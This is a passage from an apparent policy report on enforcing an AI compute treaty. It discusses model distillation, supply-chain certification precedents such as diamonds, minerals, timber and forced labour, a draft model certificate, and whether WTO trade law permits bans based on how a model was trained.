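These figures may overstate the protection. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, whereas a real developer would go on to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Some defences that had seemed effective failed after this extra training. Students trained on data easily available from current services improved as much as students trained on the full hidden traces. In OpenAI's experiments, however, students trained on exact traces stayed ahead of those trained on summaries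 even after light reinforcement learning. The amount of further training may explain the difference.

Only the teacher's developer can use these defences, and only on a closed model. They could help stop outsiders from copying the abilities of treaty countries' own models, but they can't stop anyone from distilling a restricted open-weight model.

### Why a compute test misses distillation

A treaty could try to catch distilled models by counting the teacher's compute as part of the student's training. Moonshot's alleged campaign shows how little this would add. Assume that each of the 23 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens and that the teacher had 100 billion active parameters. Anthropic does not publish the real figures. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the teacher's compute would be:

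2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (23 × 10⁶ × 2,000) ≈ 9.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

If K3's training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, the working figure used earlier, the teacher's share is 0.09 per cent. The real share for K3 would be lower, since some of these exchanges took place after its release. If each exchange used 20,000 tokens, including the text the teacher read, the share would still be only 0.9 per cent. Under the original assumptions, the computation for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges equals 0.6 per cent of a run that size.

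An earlier calculation put the teacher's share at 25 per cent, but that was for a student trained only on the teacher's answers. A large model learns mostly from ordinary text, and the teacher's answers have a large effect on it even though they are a small part of its training data.

The same arithmetic applies to the case that would matter most for a treaty. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 were restricted, and a company in a treaty country used it to generate the same 46 billion tokens. This would take 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 0.1 per cent of V3's training compute. At $2 per chip-hour and the efficiency of V3's training run, it would cost less than $6,000. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the efficiency it would cost about $56,000, compared with $5.6 million for the original training.

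A limit on the share of training tokens, as suggested earlier for distilled models, has the same weakness. The 46 billion tokens would be only 0.3 per cent of the 14.8 trillion used for DeepSeek-V3. A fixed limit would work better because a developer could not get under it by adding other text. The limit could be, for example, one billion tokens of a restricted model's unpublished answers, which is 500,000 exchanges of the assumed length.

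To apply the limit, inspectors would have to examine the student model's training data. A developer that registers its training run in advance already has to declare this data, so inspectors could search it for the restricted model's answers and ask where any large collection of machine-written text came from. The developer could make the search harder by having a permitted model reword every answer. Inspectors would then depend on records of how the developer made the data, and on employees willing to say which model it had used.

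## Certificates and supply-chain checks: diamonds, minerals, timber and forced labour

Inspectors who have checked a training run need a way to pass their findings to hosts and officials in other countries. For ordinary goods, the usual method is a chain of custody, a set of documents that follows a product from its source to the buyer. Governments have used these documents for more than twenty years to restrict diamonds, metals, timber and cotton by source, even though the restricted goods look like lawful ones.

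### Diamonds: a certificate for every parcel

The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, tries to keep rough (uncut) diamonds from financing rebel armies. Participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another, under a waiver from world trade rules. The scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the EU counts as one (IANS, *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility*, 2026).

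A lawful shipment goes through three steps:

1. A government office in the exporting country verifies the source of the stones, packs them for transport in a tamper-resistant container and issues a numbered certificate. Guidance from the Responsible Jewellery Council explains that the certificate describes the contents and gives the country of origin.
2. The importer shows customs the certificate, and officials may open the container and examine the stones.
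3. The importing government confirms the arrival to the exporting country.

The last two steps come from the UK government's *Conflict Diamonds and the Kimberley Process*, which adds that customs may seize stones that arrive without an intact seal and a validated certificate.

The trader must therefore provide the proof, but a valid certificate is normally enough. The certificate's reliability depends on how well the exporting government knows its own mines, and mines are hardest to track where thousands of people dig by hand in riverbeds. Trade records allow a rough check, because a country should not export more diamonds than it mines or imports. In 2004 the participants expelled the Republic of the Congo, which could not account for the large quantities it was exporting.

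Evaluations of the scheme are fairly favourable. Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024), in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*, divided Africa into grid cells and compared those likely to have diamonds in river gravel, which people can mine with hand tools, with the rest. After the scheme began, armed conflict fell significantly and permanently in the diamond cells relative to the others. Some of this may be coincidence, since the civil wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, both partly financed by diamonds, ended in 2002. *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2022) found that trade between two countries rose when both took part, and that the scheme reduced exports from countries with internal conflicts. Both effects would be desirable in an AI treaty, the first because it gives outsiders a reason to join.

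The scheme's main weakness is its definition of a conflict diamond, which covers only stones that finance rebels. Participants allowed Zimbabwe to export diamonds from its Marange fields although critics accused government forces of violence against the diggers. That decision led the campaign group Global Witness to withdraw, according to Justice et Paix's *Does the Kimberley Process have a future?*. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that a meeting in New Delhi ended on 4 December 2026 without agreement on a broader definition. The participants decide by consensus, so a few can block a change that most support. If an AI treaty needed every party's consent to update its list of controlled chips, the list could be obsolete within a few years.

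### Conflict minerals: audits at the smelter

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, an American financial law from 2010, covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours. Companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission must ask where any of these metals in their products came from, investigate further if they may have come from the Congo region, and publish what they find. The section does not ban companies from buying or using the metals.

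A phone maker may be half a dozen suppliers away from the mine, so it sends a questionnaire down the chain to find out which smelters and refiners supplied the metal. Auditors visit those smelters, compare the ore they bought with the metal they sold, and check the papers from the mines. This works because there are only a few hundred relevant smelters in the world, compared with many thousands of mines and manufacturers. The smelter is also the last place where anyone can check where the ore came from, since melting mixes material from different mines.

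The EU's conflict minerals regulation has applied since January 2021 and covers conflict areas anywhere in the world. Importers of ores and metals above certain annual volumes must investigate their suppliers and obtain independent audits. The regulation does not cover imports of finished phones.

The American rule had disappointing results. The Government Accountability Office found that about two-thirds of companies filing the first reports, in 2014, could not determine their minerals' country of origin. Ten years later the office found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and linked the rule to a spread of violence around informal gold mines. Certifying individual mines seems to have worked better locally. The probability of conflict within 10 kilometres of certified gold mines fell by 31 per cent over three years compared with uncertified mines in the same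 territory. Armed groups may have moved to uncertified mines, so violence may not have fallen overall.

Some buyers avoided the region altogether, so people who had nothing to do with armed groups lost income. A six-month mining ban by the Congolese government contributed to the loss. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, estimated that the probability of infant death more than doubled in villages near the affected mines.

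### Timber and deforestation: coordinates for every plot

The EU Timber Regulation, which took effect in 2013, bans illegally harvested timber and requires the first company to sell a timber product in the EU to investigate the risk that the timber is illegal. In most cases, officials have to show that the investigation was inadequate. A 2021 European Commission review found that enforcement varied widely between countries.

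Its replacement, the EU Deforestation Regulation, also covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soy. According to the European Commission, companies must be able to prove that their products do not come from recently deforested land. Each company collects the coordinates of every plot that supplied it, checks that nobody cleared the land after 31 December 2020, assesses whether production broke local law, and then files a statement in an EU database. Officials can compare the coordinates with satellite images, and each year they must check 1, 3 or 9 per cent of the companies involved, depending on the producing country's risk.

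After two postponements, the regulation is due to apply from 30 December 2026 to large and medium companies, and to small companies that the timber rule already covers. Other small companies have until 30 June 2027. The December date had not changed by the end of October, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026). The Commission hopes the law will cut emissions by at least 32 million tonnes of carbon a year, but nobody can evaluate its effect before it applies.

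### Forced labour: goods presumed tainted

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA), a US law in effect since June 2022, is much stricter. Officials presume that forced labour went into anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region or by a company on a published list, and they refuse it entry unless the importer proves otherwise. Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026) reports that the government added 43 companies to the list in August 2026, the largest expansion so far. That brought the total to 187.

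McAllister, Akers and colleagues (2026), in *New Compliance Tools*, describe two routes under the latest guidance from the customs agency CBP:

- If CBP only suspects a link to Xinjiang or a listed company, it may detain or exclude the goods. A detention notice gives the importer 30 days to respond. The importer can show that the supply chain has no such link, or accept the link and prove that nobody used forced labour.
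- If CBP has established the link, it excludes the goods. The importer has 180 days to protest, and can otherwise export or destroy them.

An importer who accepts the link needs "clear and convincing" evidence, one of the highest standards in American trade law. A gap in one supplier's records can make the case fail, and CBP is unlikely to accept affidavits, redacted papers or untranslated documents.

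Few importers get stopped goods released. Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) reports that CBP stopped about 7,325 shipments in the 2025 fiscal year and eventually released about 6.5 per cent of them. McAllister and colleagues give 17,651 detained and 10,959 refused from the start of that fiscal year to April 2026. The two counts do not match, probably because CBP counts individual import transactions in its newer statistics.

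A low release rate does not prove that the other goods were tainted. The 17,651 shipments were worth $294.76 million, or about $16,700 each. Tracing every supplier could easily cost more than that, so many importers may have given up on clean goods.

### Three ways to keep custody

Each of these schemes has to deal with the fact that factories mix materials from different sources. There are three standard approaches.

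| Approach | What the factory does | What the buyer knows | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Keeps one source's material apart throughout | Which farm or mine supplied the product | One registered run on a known set of chips |
| Segregated | Mixes material from approved sources only | That everything in the product came from approved sources | Training across several data centres that hold only licensed chips |
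| Mass balance | Mixes approved and other material, but limits how much it sells as approved | That the factory bought enough approved material to cover its claims | Cloud company mixes licensed and smuggled chips, and sells "licensed hours" on paper |

Mass balance follows a simple formula:

amount sold as approved ≤ approved material bought × yield

Suppose a factory buys 300 tonnes of approved cocoa beans and 700 tonnes of unapproved beans, and gets 80 tonnes of product from every 100 tonnes of beans. It can sell 240 tonnes as approved, although a bar made from it may contain no approved cocoa. This still helps approved farmers, because the factory must buy more from them to sell more under the label.

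Mass balance would not do this for chips. A cloud company with 2,000 licensed H100s and 2,000 smuggled ones would have 4.32 million chip-hours from each group in 90 days. Under mass balance, it could assign the licensed hours to models for the treaty countries and the smuggled hours to models for its home market, without switching off any smuggled chips. A model certificate should therefore require at least segregation. The EU deforestation rule similarly rejects mass balance when it mixes in goods of unknown origin.

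### How restricted goods get through

Forged certificates are the most obvious problem. The Kimberley Process has warned about fake papers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Van Bockstael, in *Although False KP Certificates Are Rare, Industry Caution Is Still Recommended*, says alerts arrive several times a year but such certificates are rare. However, he chairs one of the scheme's working groups, and nobody can count the forgeries that officials miss. A digital signature would make a certificate for an AI model very hard to forge, but it would not stop someone from obtaining a genuine certificate by lying.

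Mixing at a middle stage is harder to prevent. Xinjiang grew about 23 per cent of the world's cotton in 2020 and 2021. The Financial Express' *US customs finds garments made with banned Chinese cotton* describes how factories in Vietnam, Cambodia and Bangladesh import Chinese fabric and sew it into clothes for the United States. The labels on these clothes may truthfully name the country where they were sewn. In October 2026, eight US lawmakers asked the government about such goods, according to IANS's *US lawmakers escalate pressure on DHS over Xinjiang-linked forced‑labour imports* (2026). The equivalent for a model is fine-tuning by a company in a third country.

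Sellers can also take restricted goods to a different market. Under the UFLPA, for example, an importer may export goods that CBP has refused. Smugglers can bring goods back under another country's name. After the Kimberley participants suspended the Central African Republic in 2013, UN investigators estimated that smugglers had taken about 140,000 carats of diamonds out of the country by late 2014. The investigative group Earthsight estimated in *Blood-Stained Birch* (2025) that the EU had imported more than €1.5 billion of sanctioned Russian plywood, much of it relabelled in third countries.

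The United States has begun to press other markets to ban forced-labour imports. In July 2026, Covington reports, it imposed tariffs on 60 economies that it judged had failed to adopt or enforce such a ban. Trager and colleagues similarly propose, for AI, making a country's certification depend on its own import bans.

### Testing the goods against the papers

Laboratories can sometimes check a claim about a product's origin. Elements such as hydrogen and oxygen have heavier and lighter forms, called isotopes, whose proportions in rain and soil vary from place to place. Plants absorb these isotopes, so a laboratory can compare the proportions in cotton or wood with those in reference samples from the place named in the product's paperwork.

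DNA testing identifies the species of a piece of timber and, if scientists have sampled enough trees, sometimes the region it came from. It can also match a plank to a stump. In a 2021 trial over maple stolen from a national forest in Washington State, prosecutors used DNA to link wood a sawmill had bought to the remains of three trees. Heat and chemicals damage DNA, so the method is less reliable for heavily processed wood.

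The tests have exposed many false labels. Schenkman reports in *Cotton traced to Xinjiang, China, present in over 800 products* that an isotope study found Xinjiang cotton in 19 per cent of 822 products. That is about 156 products; the headline mistakenly gives the number tested. Of the products that contained Xinjiang cotton and claimed a single origin, 57 per cent were labelled as containing only American cotton. Applied DNA Sciences took part in the study and has an interest in the result because it sells supply-chain testing. But CBP's own tests found Xinjiang cotton in 15 per cent of 86 samples of clothes and shoes, as Fashion Dive notes. With so few samples, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8 to 23 per cent, so the two results are compatible.

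About two-thirds of the positive products in the larger study were blends, which are harder to interpret because the signals of different regions combine. The test also identifies only where the cotton was grown. It can't distinguish cotton picked under duress from cotton picked willingly beside it, because both have the same isotopes. Similarly, a model's weights don't show whether the chips used to train it were licensed or smuggled. Customs agencies use isotope tests mainly to decide whose documents to question.

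### Which company is the smelter?

An AI treaty would need a stage with few companies, good records and no easy way round. Three kinds of company come close.

Chip makers are the fewest in number, and they know their first customers. But they don't know who has the chips after a resale or what the chips have computed, so their records can support a certificate but aren't enough evidence to issue one.

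Data-centre operators are the closest equivalent to smelters, because their facilities are where chips are used to produce model weights. They also have billing records and can let auditors in. The number of operators that would need checking depends on the compute threshold. Few could supply the roughly 38,000 H100s needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but far more could supply the 380 or so needed for a run of the same length at 10²⁴ FLOP.

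Large model hosts are easier to reach, but they see only the finished model file. They are like a metal importer, who can ask the smelter for an audit but cannot examine the ore.

The best arrangement would probably follow the EU minerals rule, with data centres audited and hosts legally required to ask for the audit. Smelters outside Europe accept audits because their customers want them. A data centre in a non-party country might do the same to keep foreign clients, if its government allowed inspectors in.

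The treaty would also have to say what happens after the narrow stage. India cuts and polishes more than 90 per cent of the world's diamonds, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). A Kimberley certificate covers only rough stones, so the official paper trail ends when cutting begins. A model certificate would have the same gap if it stopped applying once the model was first fine-tuned.

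### A draft certificate

The table fills in a certificate for an imaginary model from a treaty country. The developer trained it on licensed controlled chips.

| Field | Example entry | How somebody can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Number, issuer and date | No. 147, national inspectorate, March 2029 | Digital signature and public register |
| Hash of the weights | One for the original file and one for each approved compressed version | The host recomputes it |
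| Size and training text | 40 billion active parameters, 16.7 trillion tokens | The rule of thumb gives 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Work on controlled chips | 3.28 million chip-hours on H100s | Repeated training segments and the data centre's ledger |
| Place and dates | One data centre, 1,520 chips, 90 days, registered before the start | 1,520 × 2,160 hours = 3.28 million |
| Chip licences | Licence numbers covering all 1,520 chips | The governments that issued them |
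| Custody | Segregated, with no unlicensed chips found on the site | Inspection of the site |
| Parent models | None | Comparison with the weights of known models |
| Other models' answers | 200 million unpublished tokens from certificate no. 92 | Search of the training data |
| Limits of the finding | Up to 2 × 10²³ FLOP unexplained, and no search for undeclared sites | The inspectors' report |

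The hash ties the certificate to the model more tightly than a sealed box ties one to diamonds. It is almost too strict, because a host that compresses the model to save memory gets a different hash. Either the developer has to register common compressed versions or the host has to document the conversion. Customers can't compute the hash of a closed model, so inspectors would have to check the file on the company's servers.

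A certificate for a file also covers every copy of it, so a model needs only one, whereas diamond exporters need a new certificate for each parcel. If inspectors later find that the developer lied, they can mark the model's certificate as withdrawn in the register, and every host will see the change.

The register would also allow the kind of check that caught the Republic of the Congo, which can find discrepancies that no single certificate would reveal. Suppose a data centre has 2,048 chips, which can provide at most 4.4 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the certificates for that period add up to 6 million chip-hours, at least 1.6 million of them came from somewhere else or never existed.

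### Presuming guilt or proving a breach

The UFLPA requires importers to prove that their goods were not made with forced labour. Under the EU's Forced Labour Regulation, which applies from December 2027, the burden of proof falls on officials, but they may decide on the facts available to them if a company refuses to cooperate.

In a hypothetical example, non-parties release 100 large models, of which 70 are restricted and 30 are lawful. If models are presumed restricted unless their developers prove otherwise, a third of the lawful developers prove their case, and two restricted ones succeed with false evidence. If officials must instead prove a breach, they do so for 20 models and make no mistakes.

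| Rule | Restricted models kept out | Restricted models on sale | Lawful models kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of breach | 68 | 2 | 20 |
| Officials must prove breach | 20 | 50 | 0 |

Inspectors should have to prove a breach in a treaty country, because they can gather the evidence themselves. If the same were required in a non-party country, a developer could avoid the trade restrictions by disclosing nothing.

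The presumption need not cover every large model from a non-party. The UFLPA limits its presumption to one region and a list of named companies. A treaty could likewise presume a breach only when inspectors have a confirmed trace of controlled chips, when the model comes from a listed developer or data centre, or when a developer has refused a reasonable request for records. To rebut the presumption, the developer should only have to show that the model was more likely than not trained lawfully, which is a lower standard than "clear and convincing" evidence.

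### What an honest small developer would have to do

Certificates usually favour large companies, because much of the cost of an inspection is the same whatever the size of the training run. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price and efficiency, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 817,000 chip-hours and costs $1.6 million. A hypothetical $200,000 inspection would add about 12 per cent to that cost, but only about 0.1 per cent to the cost of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

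The developer would have to register before training, save checkpoints, keep the data in order, and rent chips only from operators that allow inspections. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because small developers often use whatever chips are cheapest that week, sometimes from several providers, and a university may train on a cluster that dozens of groups share. If one provider lacked proper licence records, the developer could lose its certificate, much as an importer can lose a UFLPA case over one undocumented supplier.

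Most small developers should not need the full procedure. The EU has replaced the deforestation statement with a simplified declaration for small producers, according to EY's *EU Deforestation Regulation application postponed to 30 December 2026* (2026). A model trained from scratch below the threshold could similarly carry a one-page declaration of its size, training tokens and chips. A hospital that fine-tunes a certified model could give that model's certificate number, the compute it used for fine-tuning and the names of any other models whose answers it used. Officials would check a random sample of these declarations and fine anyone who lied.

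A small developer in a non-party country whose government refuses inspections may have trained on lawful chips but has no way to get a certificate. It is in much the same position as the Congolese miners whose buyers left. The treaty could let it train in an inspected data centre in a member country, under a licence from the host government, or accept an audit of its cloud provider there. Either option would do little to weaken the treaty, because inspectors would see the chips in use.

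## Whether world trade law allows restrictions based on how a model was made

A country that stays out of an AI treaty keeps its rights under older treaties. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, including the United States and China, and any of them could file a complaint if the AI treaty's parties barred its models. The parties could not simply cite their own agreement, because a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it. In *EC – Biotech* (2006), a WTO panel held that it did not have to consider an environmental treaty that some WTO members had not joined.

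### Is a model a good or a service?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. GATT's main rules apply to all goods, but some of the most important GATS rules apply only in sectors a country has agreed to open.

| How the model reaches the customer | Likely treatment | What a ban would have to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
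| On a disc, or inside a phone, car or robot | Good | All the GATT rules |
| As answers from the developer's server | Service | GATS, depending on the importing country's commitments |
| As a downloaded file | Unsettled | Possibly either agreement |

Downloaded models are hard to classify under WTO rules. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) explains that members have argued for years about how to classify downloaded software without reaching agreement, and have not discussed AI models in that context. The best argument for calling weights a good is that the same file on a disc would be one. The argument against is that a download involves no physical object for customs to inspect. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, rejects a general classification of generative AI as goods and starts from the services rules instead. A third possibility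 is to treat a download as an intellectual property licence. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property would then protect the owner against copying, but it gives nobody a right to sell in a foreign market.

Hosted models are easier to classify under trade law. Chander, in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, argues that GATS covers services regardless of the technology used to deliver them. He relies on *China – Audiovisual Products* (2009), in which the WTO's Appellate Body held that China's promise to open the distribution of recordings included electronic distribution. Soprana likewise concludes in a thesis that AI policies fall under GATS if they affect trade in services.

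At least 77 countries have made commitments on data processing, according to Chander, and a general-purpose chatbot might fit that category. A model sold for one job would probably be classified under the service it performs. A country that has opened data processing but not medicine could therefore refuse a foreign model that diagnoses skin cancer.

### Duties on downloads after the Yaoundé conference

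In 1998, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed this moratorium at most of their ministerial conferences. It expired in March 2026, when the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended without agreement. The US trade representative's office, in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members supported. The two countries had proposed a two-year extension instead, according to Jose's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026). In May, Turkey dropped its opposition to a temporary extension, but members took no decision on the moratorium at their October meeting, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports.

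Members never agreed on what the moratorium covered. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) counts software as covered, but India and South Africa argued that it applied only to the transmission itself and left members free to tax the content. Indonesia created a tariff heading for downloaded software in 2018 and set the duty at zero.

Two groups have since made narrower promises. In March, 67 members adopted a way to bring into effect among themselves an e-commerce agreement that permanently bans these duties. From 8 May, 23 members made a similar pledge. Both cover the content as well as the signal, and Jose warns that members joining the second may be giving up the exceptions that trade agreements usually contain. Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) reports that the United States criticised the WTO's head for accepting the deposit of the e-commerce agreement,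 while the EU defended her.

A party to the AI treaty that has joined either group could not charge a customs duty on a model from another member of that group. It could probably still charge the cloud companies that host the model, since that would be an internal tax. The moratorium covered only duties, so its expiry does not affect a ban.

### The rules a ban would have to satisfy

Three rules matter most, and each appears in some form in both agreements:

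- **Most-favoured nation:** a member must give every other member's products the best treatment it gives to like products from any country.
- **National treatment:** a member must treat imports no less favourably than like domestic products.
- **No quantitative restrictions:** a member may not ban imports or exports of goods or limit them by quota. The GATS counterpart forbids limits on the number of suppliers.

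Under GATS, the most-favoured-nation rule applies to nearly all services, while the market access and national treatment rules apply only in sectors where a country has made commitments. In *US – Gambling* (2005), the Appellate Body treated an American ban on online betting as a quota of zero. Chander suggests that the same reasoning could apply to a ban on AI in a service covered by a commitment.

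The rule on quantitative restrictions also covers export controls on chips. China filed a complaint about the American controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO could not judge them because they were a matter of national security.

The first two rules depend on which products are "like". For goods, WTO tribunals compare physical properties, uses, buyers' tastes and tariff classification. Two models with the same abilities would match on all four, even if one was trained on smuggled H100s. A danger to health can make products unlike, as the Appellate Body accepted in *EC – Asbestos* (2001), but training a model on unlicensed chips doesn't make it more dangerous. Training it with a large amount of compute might, because that usually makes a model more capable. Two models are therefore more likely to count as unlike if they fall on different sides of a compute threshold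 than if they differ only in whether their chips were licensed.

There is more room to argue for such restrictions under the rules on services. Chander points out that regulators often judge a service by how the supplier works, because they cannot inspect the result in advance. For example, they check an engineer's training as well as the bridge. But the main test of whether two services are "like" is whether they compete, and models trained on smuggled chips would compete for the same customers as models trained on licensed ones.

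*Argentina – Financial Services* (2016) involved a situation similar to that of a country refusing inspections. Argentina had set stricter rules for countries that did not share tax information, and Panama complained. A panel found that services from cooperating and non-cooperating countries were "like". The Appellate Body overturned the finding because the panel had not properly examined whether the services competed. It remains unclear whether a government's refusal to share information can make its companies' services "unlike" those from other countries.

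### Taxing a chemical that has gone into something else

The first major case on production methods arose from a 1986 US law that taxed petroleum and certain chemicals to pay for cleaning up toxic waste. The law also taxed imported substances made from those chemicals. Canada, Mexico and the European Economic Community complained.

GATT's *United States – Taxes on Petroleum and Certain Imported Substances* (1987), usually called the Superfund report, reached different conclusions on two US taxes. The first was 3.5 cents a barrel higher on imported petroleum than on domestic petroleum, and the panel held that this broke the national treatment rule, however little it affected trade. The second, on imported substances made from certain chemicals, was acceptable in principle because it equalled the tax the United States would have charged on those chemicals. The Europeans objected that the pollution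 from making these substances had happened abroad. The panel answered that a government's reason for a tax did not matter if the tax fell on products.

Importers who gave no information faced a penalty of 5 per cent of the goods' value. The panel said the penalty would break national treatment because it depended on the value of the goods instead of the quantity of taxed chemicals. The panel let the law stand because the US Treasury could substitute a rate based on the predominant production method, and because the US government said it would probably never apply the penalty. GATT's members adopted the panel's report on 17 June 1987 (Raghavan, 1987, *GATT Council Adopts Panel Report on U.S. Superfund Levies*).

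The later American tax on imports made with CFCs used default weights based on the predominant production method, which fits this ruling well. Its last-resort charge of one per cent of the goods' value looks more like the penalty the panel objected to.

The same reasoning would limit a tax on training compute. At the earlier hypothetical rate of one dollar per 10¹⁹ FLOP, an official who had to assume a training token count for DeepSeek-V3 somewhere from 5 to 30 trillion could have charged between $110,000 and $670,000. A default based on comparable models would be defensible, but always charging the highest figure would resemble a penalty.

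The Superfund ruling also may not cover a compute tax, because it dealt with chemicals that factories used as materials, whereas a chip is a machine. The panel relied on a 1970 GATT working party, which agreed that governments could adjust product taxes at the border but did not agree on whether they could do the same for taxes on machinery and energy used in production. A compute tax could fall into either group.

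### Tuna caught with dolphins

In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, so fishing crews encircled the dolphins with nets to catch the tuna. Down To Earth's *The US policy to restrict tuna imports hampers free trade* gives an estimate of 133,000 dolphins killed this way in 1986. The United States banned tuna from countries whose fleets killed dolphins at more than 1.25 times the American rate. Mexico complained in November 1990, and a GATT panel issued its report, *United States – Restrictions on Imports of Tuna* (1991), the following September.

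The panel ruled against the ban. It reasoned that the national treatment rule covers regulations on tuna as a product, and that how a crew catches tuna does not affect the product. The American regulation therefore fell outside that rule, and the import ban was an illegal quantitative restriction. The panel also held that the exceptions did not let the United States protect animals outside its jurisdiction. By this logic, a ban based on training chips would be illegal even if it applied equally to domestic models.

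GATT's members never adopted this report or a similar one from 1994, so neither is binding. Howse and Regan argue that the distinction between a product and its production method had no plausible basis in the treaty's text. They have a good case, because the national treatment rule covers laws "affecting" a product's sale, and a ban on tuna caught in a certain way clearly affects that tuna's sale.

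The 1991 panel also made a narrower criticism that is still useful. Mexico could not know its limit on dolphin deaths in advance, because the limit depended on how many dolphins the American fleet killed in the same period. A treaty that tied its threshold to the best current model would create a similar problem, which a fixed number of FLOP would avoid.

The panel did accept a separate American rule on "dolphin-safe" labels, which allowed tuna without the label to be sold. Mexico challenged a later version of the rule and won at first, because the United States checked tuna from the eastern Pacific more strictly than tuna from other oceans. The United States changed its checks, and the Appellate Body accepted the label rules in 2018.

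### Shrimp, turtles and the right to set conditions

A 1989 American law banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles from shrimp nets. In practice, exporting countries had to require turtle excluder devices, which are grids with a trapdoor that lets turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

In 1998 the Appellate Body departed from the tuna panels' approach. It accepted that conservation could justify restricting imports because of how people caught them, and it noted that the turtles also migrated through American waters. The United States still lost, because of the way it had applied the law:

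- It required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, whatever their conditions.
- It refused shrimp caught with the device if the exporting country lacked certification.
- It negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas, but not with the complainants.
- It gave some Caribbean countries three years to adapt, and the complainants four months.
- It gave rejected countries no hearing and no written reasons.

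The United States kept the law but applied it differently. It accepted foreign programmes that were comparably effective, admitted individual shipments of shrimp caught with the device, and opened negotiations on protecting turtles in the Indian Ocean region. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States. It held that the United States had to make a serious effort to negotiate but did not have to reach an agreement.

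Chander follows the legal scholar Steve Charnovitz in dividing such measures into those based on how a product was made, on the policy of the producer's government, and on who the producer is. For AI models, these could be a rule against models trained on unlicensed chips, a rule against models from countries outside the agreement, and a list of banned developers. The first shrimp rule failed largely because it applied to whole countries, regardless of how crews had caught a particular shipment. Trager and colleagues' plan to ban imports from uncertified countries has the same weakness unless it adds a way to admit lawfully trained models from those countries.

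### Two identical seal furs

In 2009 the EU banned the sale of seal products because many Europeans considered commercial seal hunting cruel. It exempted products from traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Canada and Norway complained.

The Appellate Body found in 2014 that the EU's exemption for seal products from Inuit hunts broke the most-favoured-nation rule. Nearly all of Greenland's seal products qualified for it, while most Canadian and Norwegian products did not. The Appellate Body still accepted that the ban itself was necessary to protect public morals, although nothing in a fur shows who hunted the seal. The EU lost because it had done too little to help Canadian Inuit use the exemption, and because the exemption's loose wording could have let through products from commercial hunts. The EU tightened the exemption in 2015 and kept the ban.

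The ruling on the EU's ban on seal products is probably the most encouraging precedent for a rule on training chips, because it allowed the EU to reduce demand for a practice abroad that leaves no trace in the product. However, the EU had evidence of strong public feeling about seals, and few people feel as strongly about the origin of AI chips.

### Could the general exceptions save a ban?

Both agreements make exceptions to their rules for measures necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting public morals or human life. GATS also allows measures to maintain public order, but only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

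The parties could obviously claim that a treaty meant to prevent an AI catastrophe protects human life. But a rule on models is better suited to protecting companies that comply with compute limits, and neither list of exceptions includes protection from competitors. The parties could not use the exception for enforcing laws either, because the Appellate Body held in *Mexico – Taxes on Soft Drinks* (2006) that it covers a member's own laws and does not let the member enforce another country's international obligations.

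The parties would next have to show that the ban was necessary. A tribunal weighs the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade, then considers less restrictive alternatives. The WTO describes a case where adjudicators accepted that narrowing the digital divide could be a matter of public morals. The measure still failed because nobody had shown that its discriminatory parts were necessary.

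A complainant could suggest testing models for dangerous abilities instead, whatever chips the developer used. The parties could reply that tests do not discourage unlicensed training, but they would then need evidence that closing their markets does. It is doubtful that this would discourage developers with a large home market.

The exceptions also have an opening clause, usually called the chapeau, which forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail, as well as disguised restrictions on trade. The first shrimp rule and the seal exemption failed under this clause. A party that allowed its own companies to exceed the compute limit would fail too. A party that required everyone to have a licence but never gave one to an outsider might also fail.

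The definition suggested earlier has this problem because it depends on a licence from a party, and outsiders would rarely get one under a treaty like MIRI's. Letting outsiders train in inspected data centres would be a strong answer if the parties actually granted them access.

### The security exception

GATT and GATS also let a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must fall into one of a few categories, which include dealings in nuclear material, supplies for the military, and action during war or "other emergency in international relations". A further clause covers action under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace. But China and the United States can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to require a ban on either country's models.

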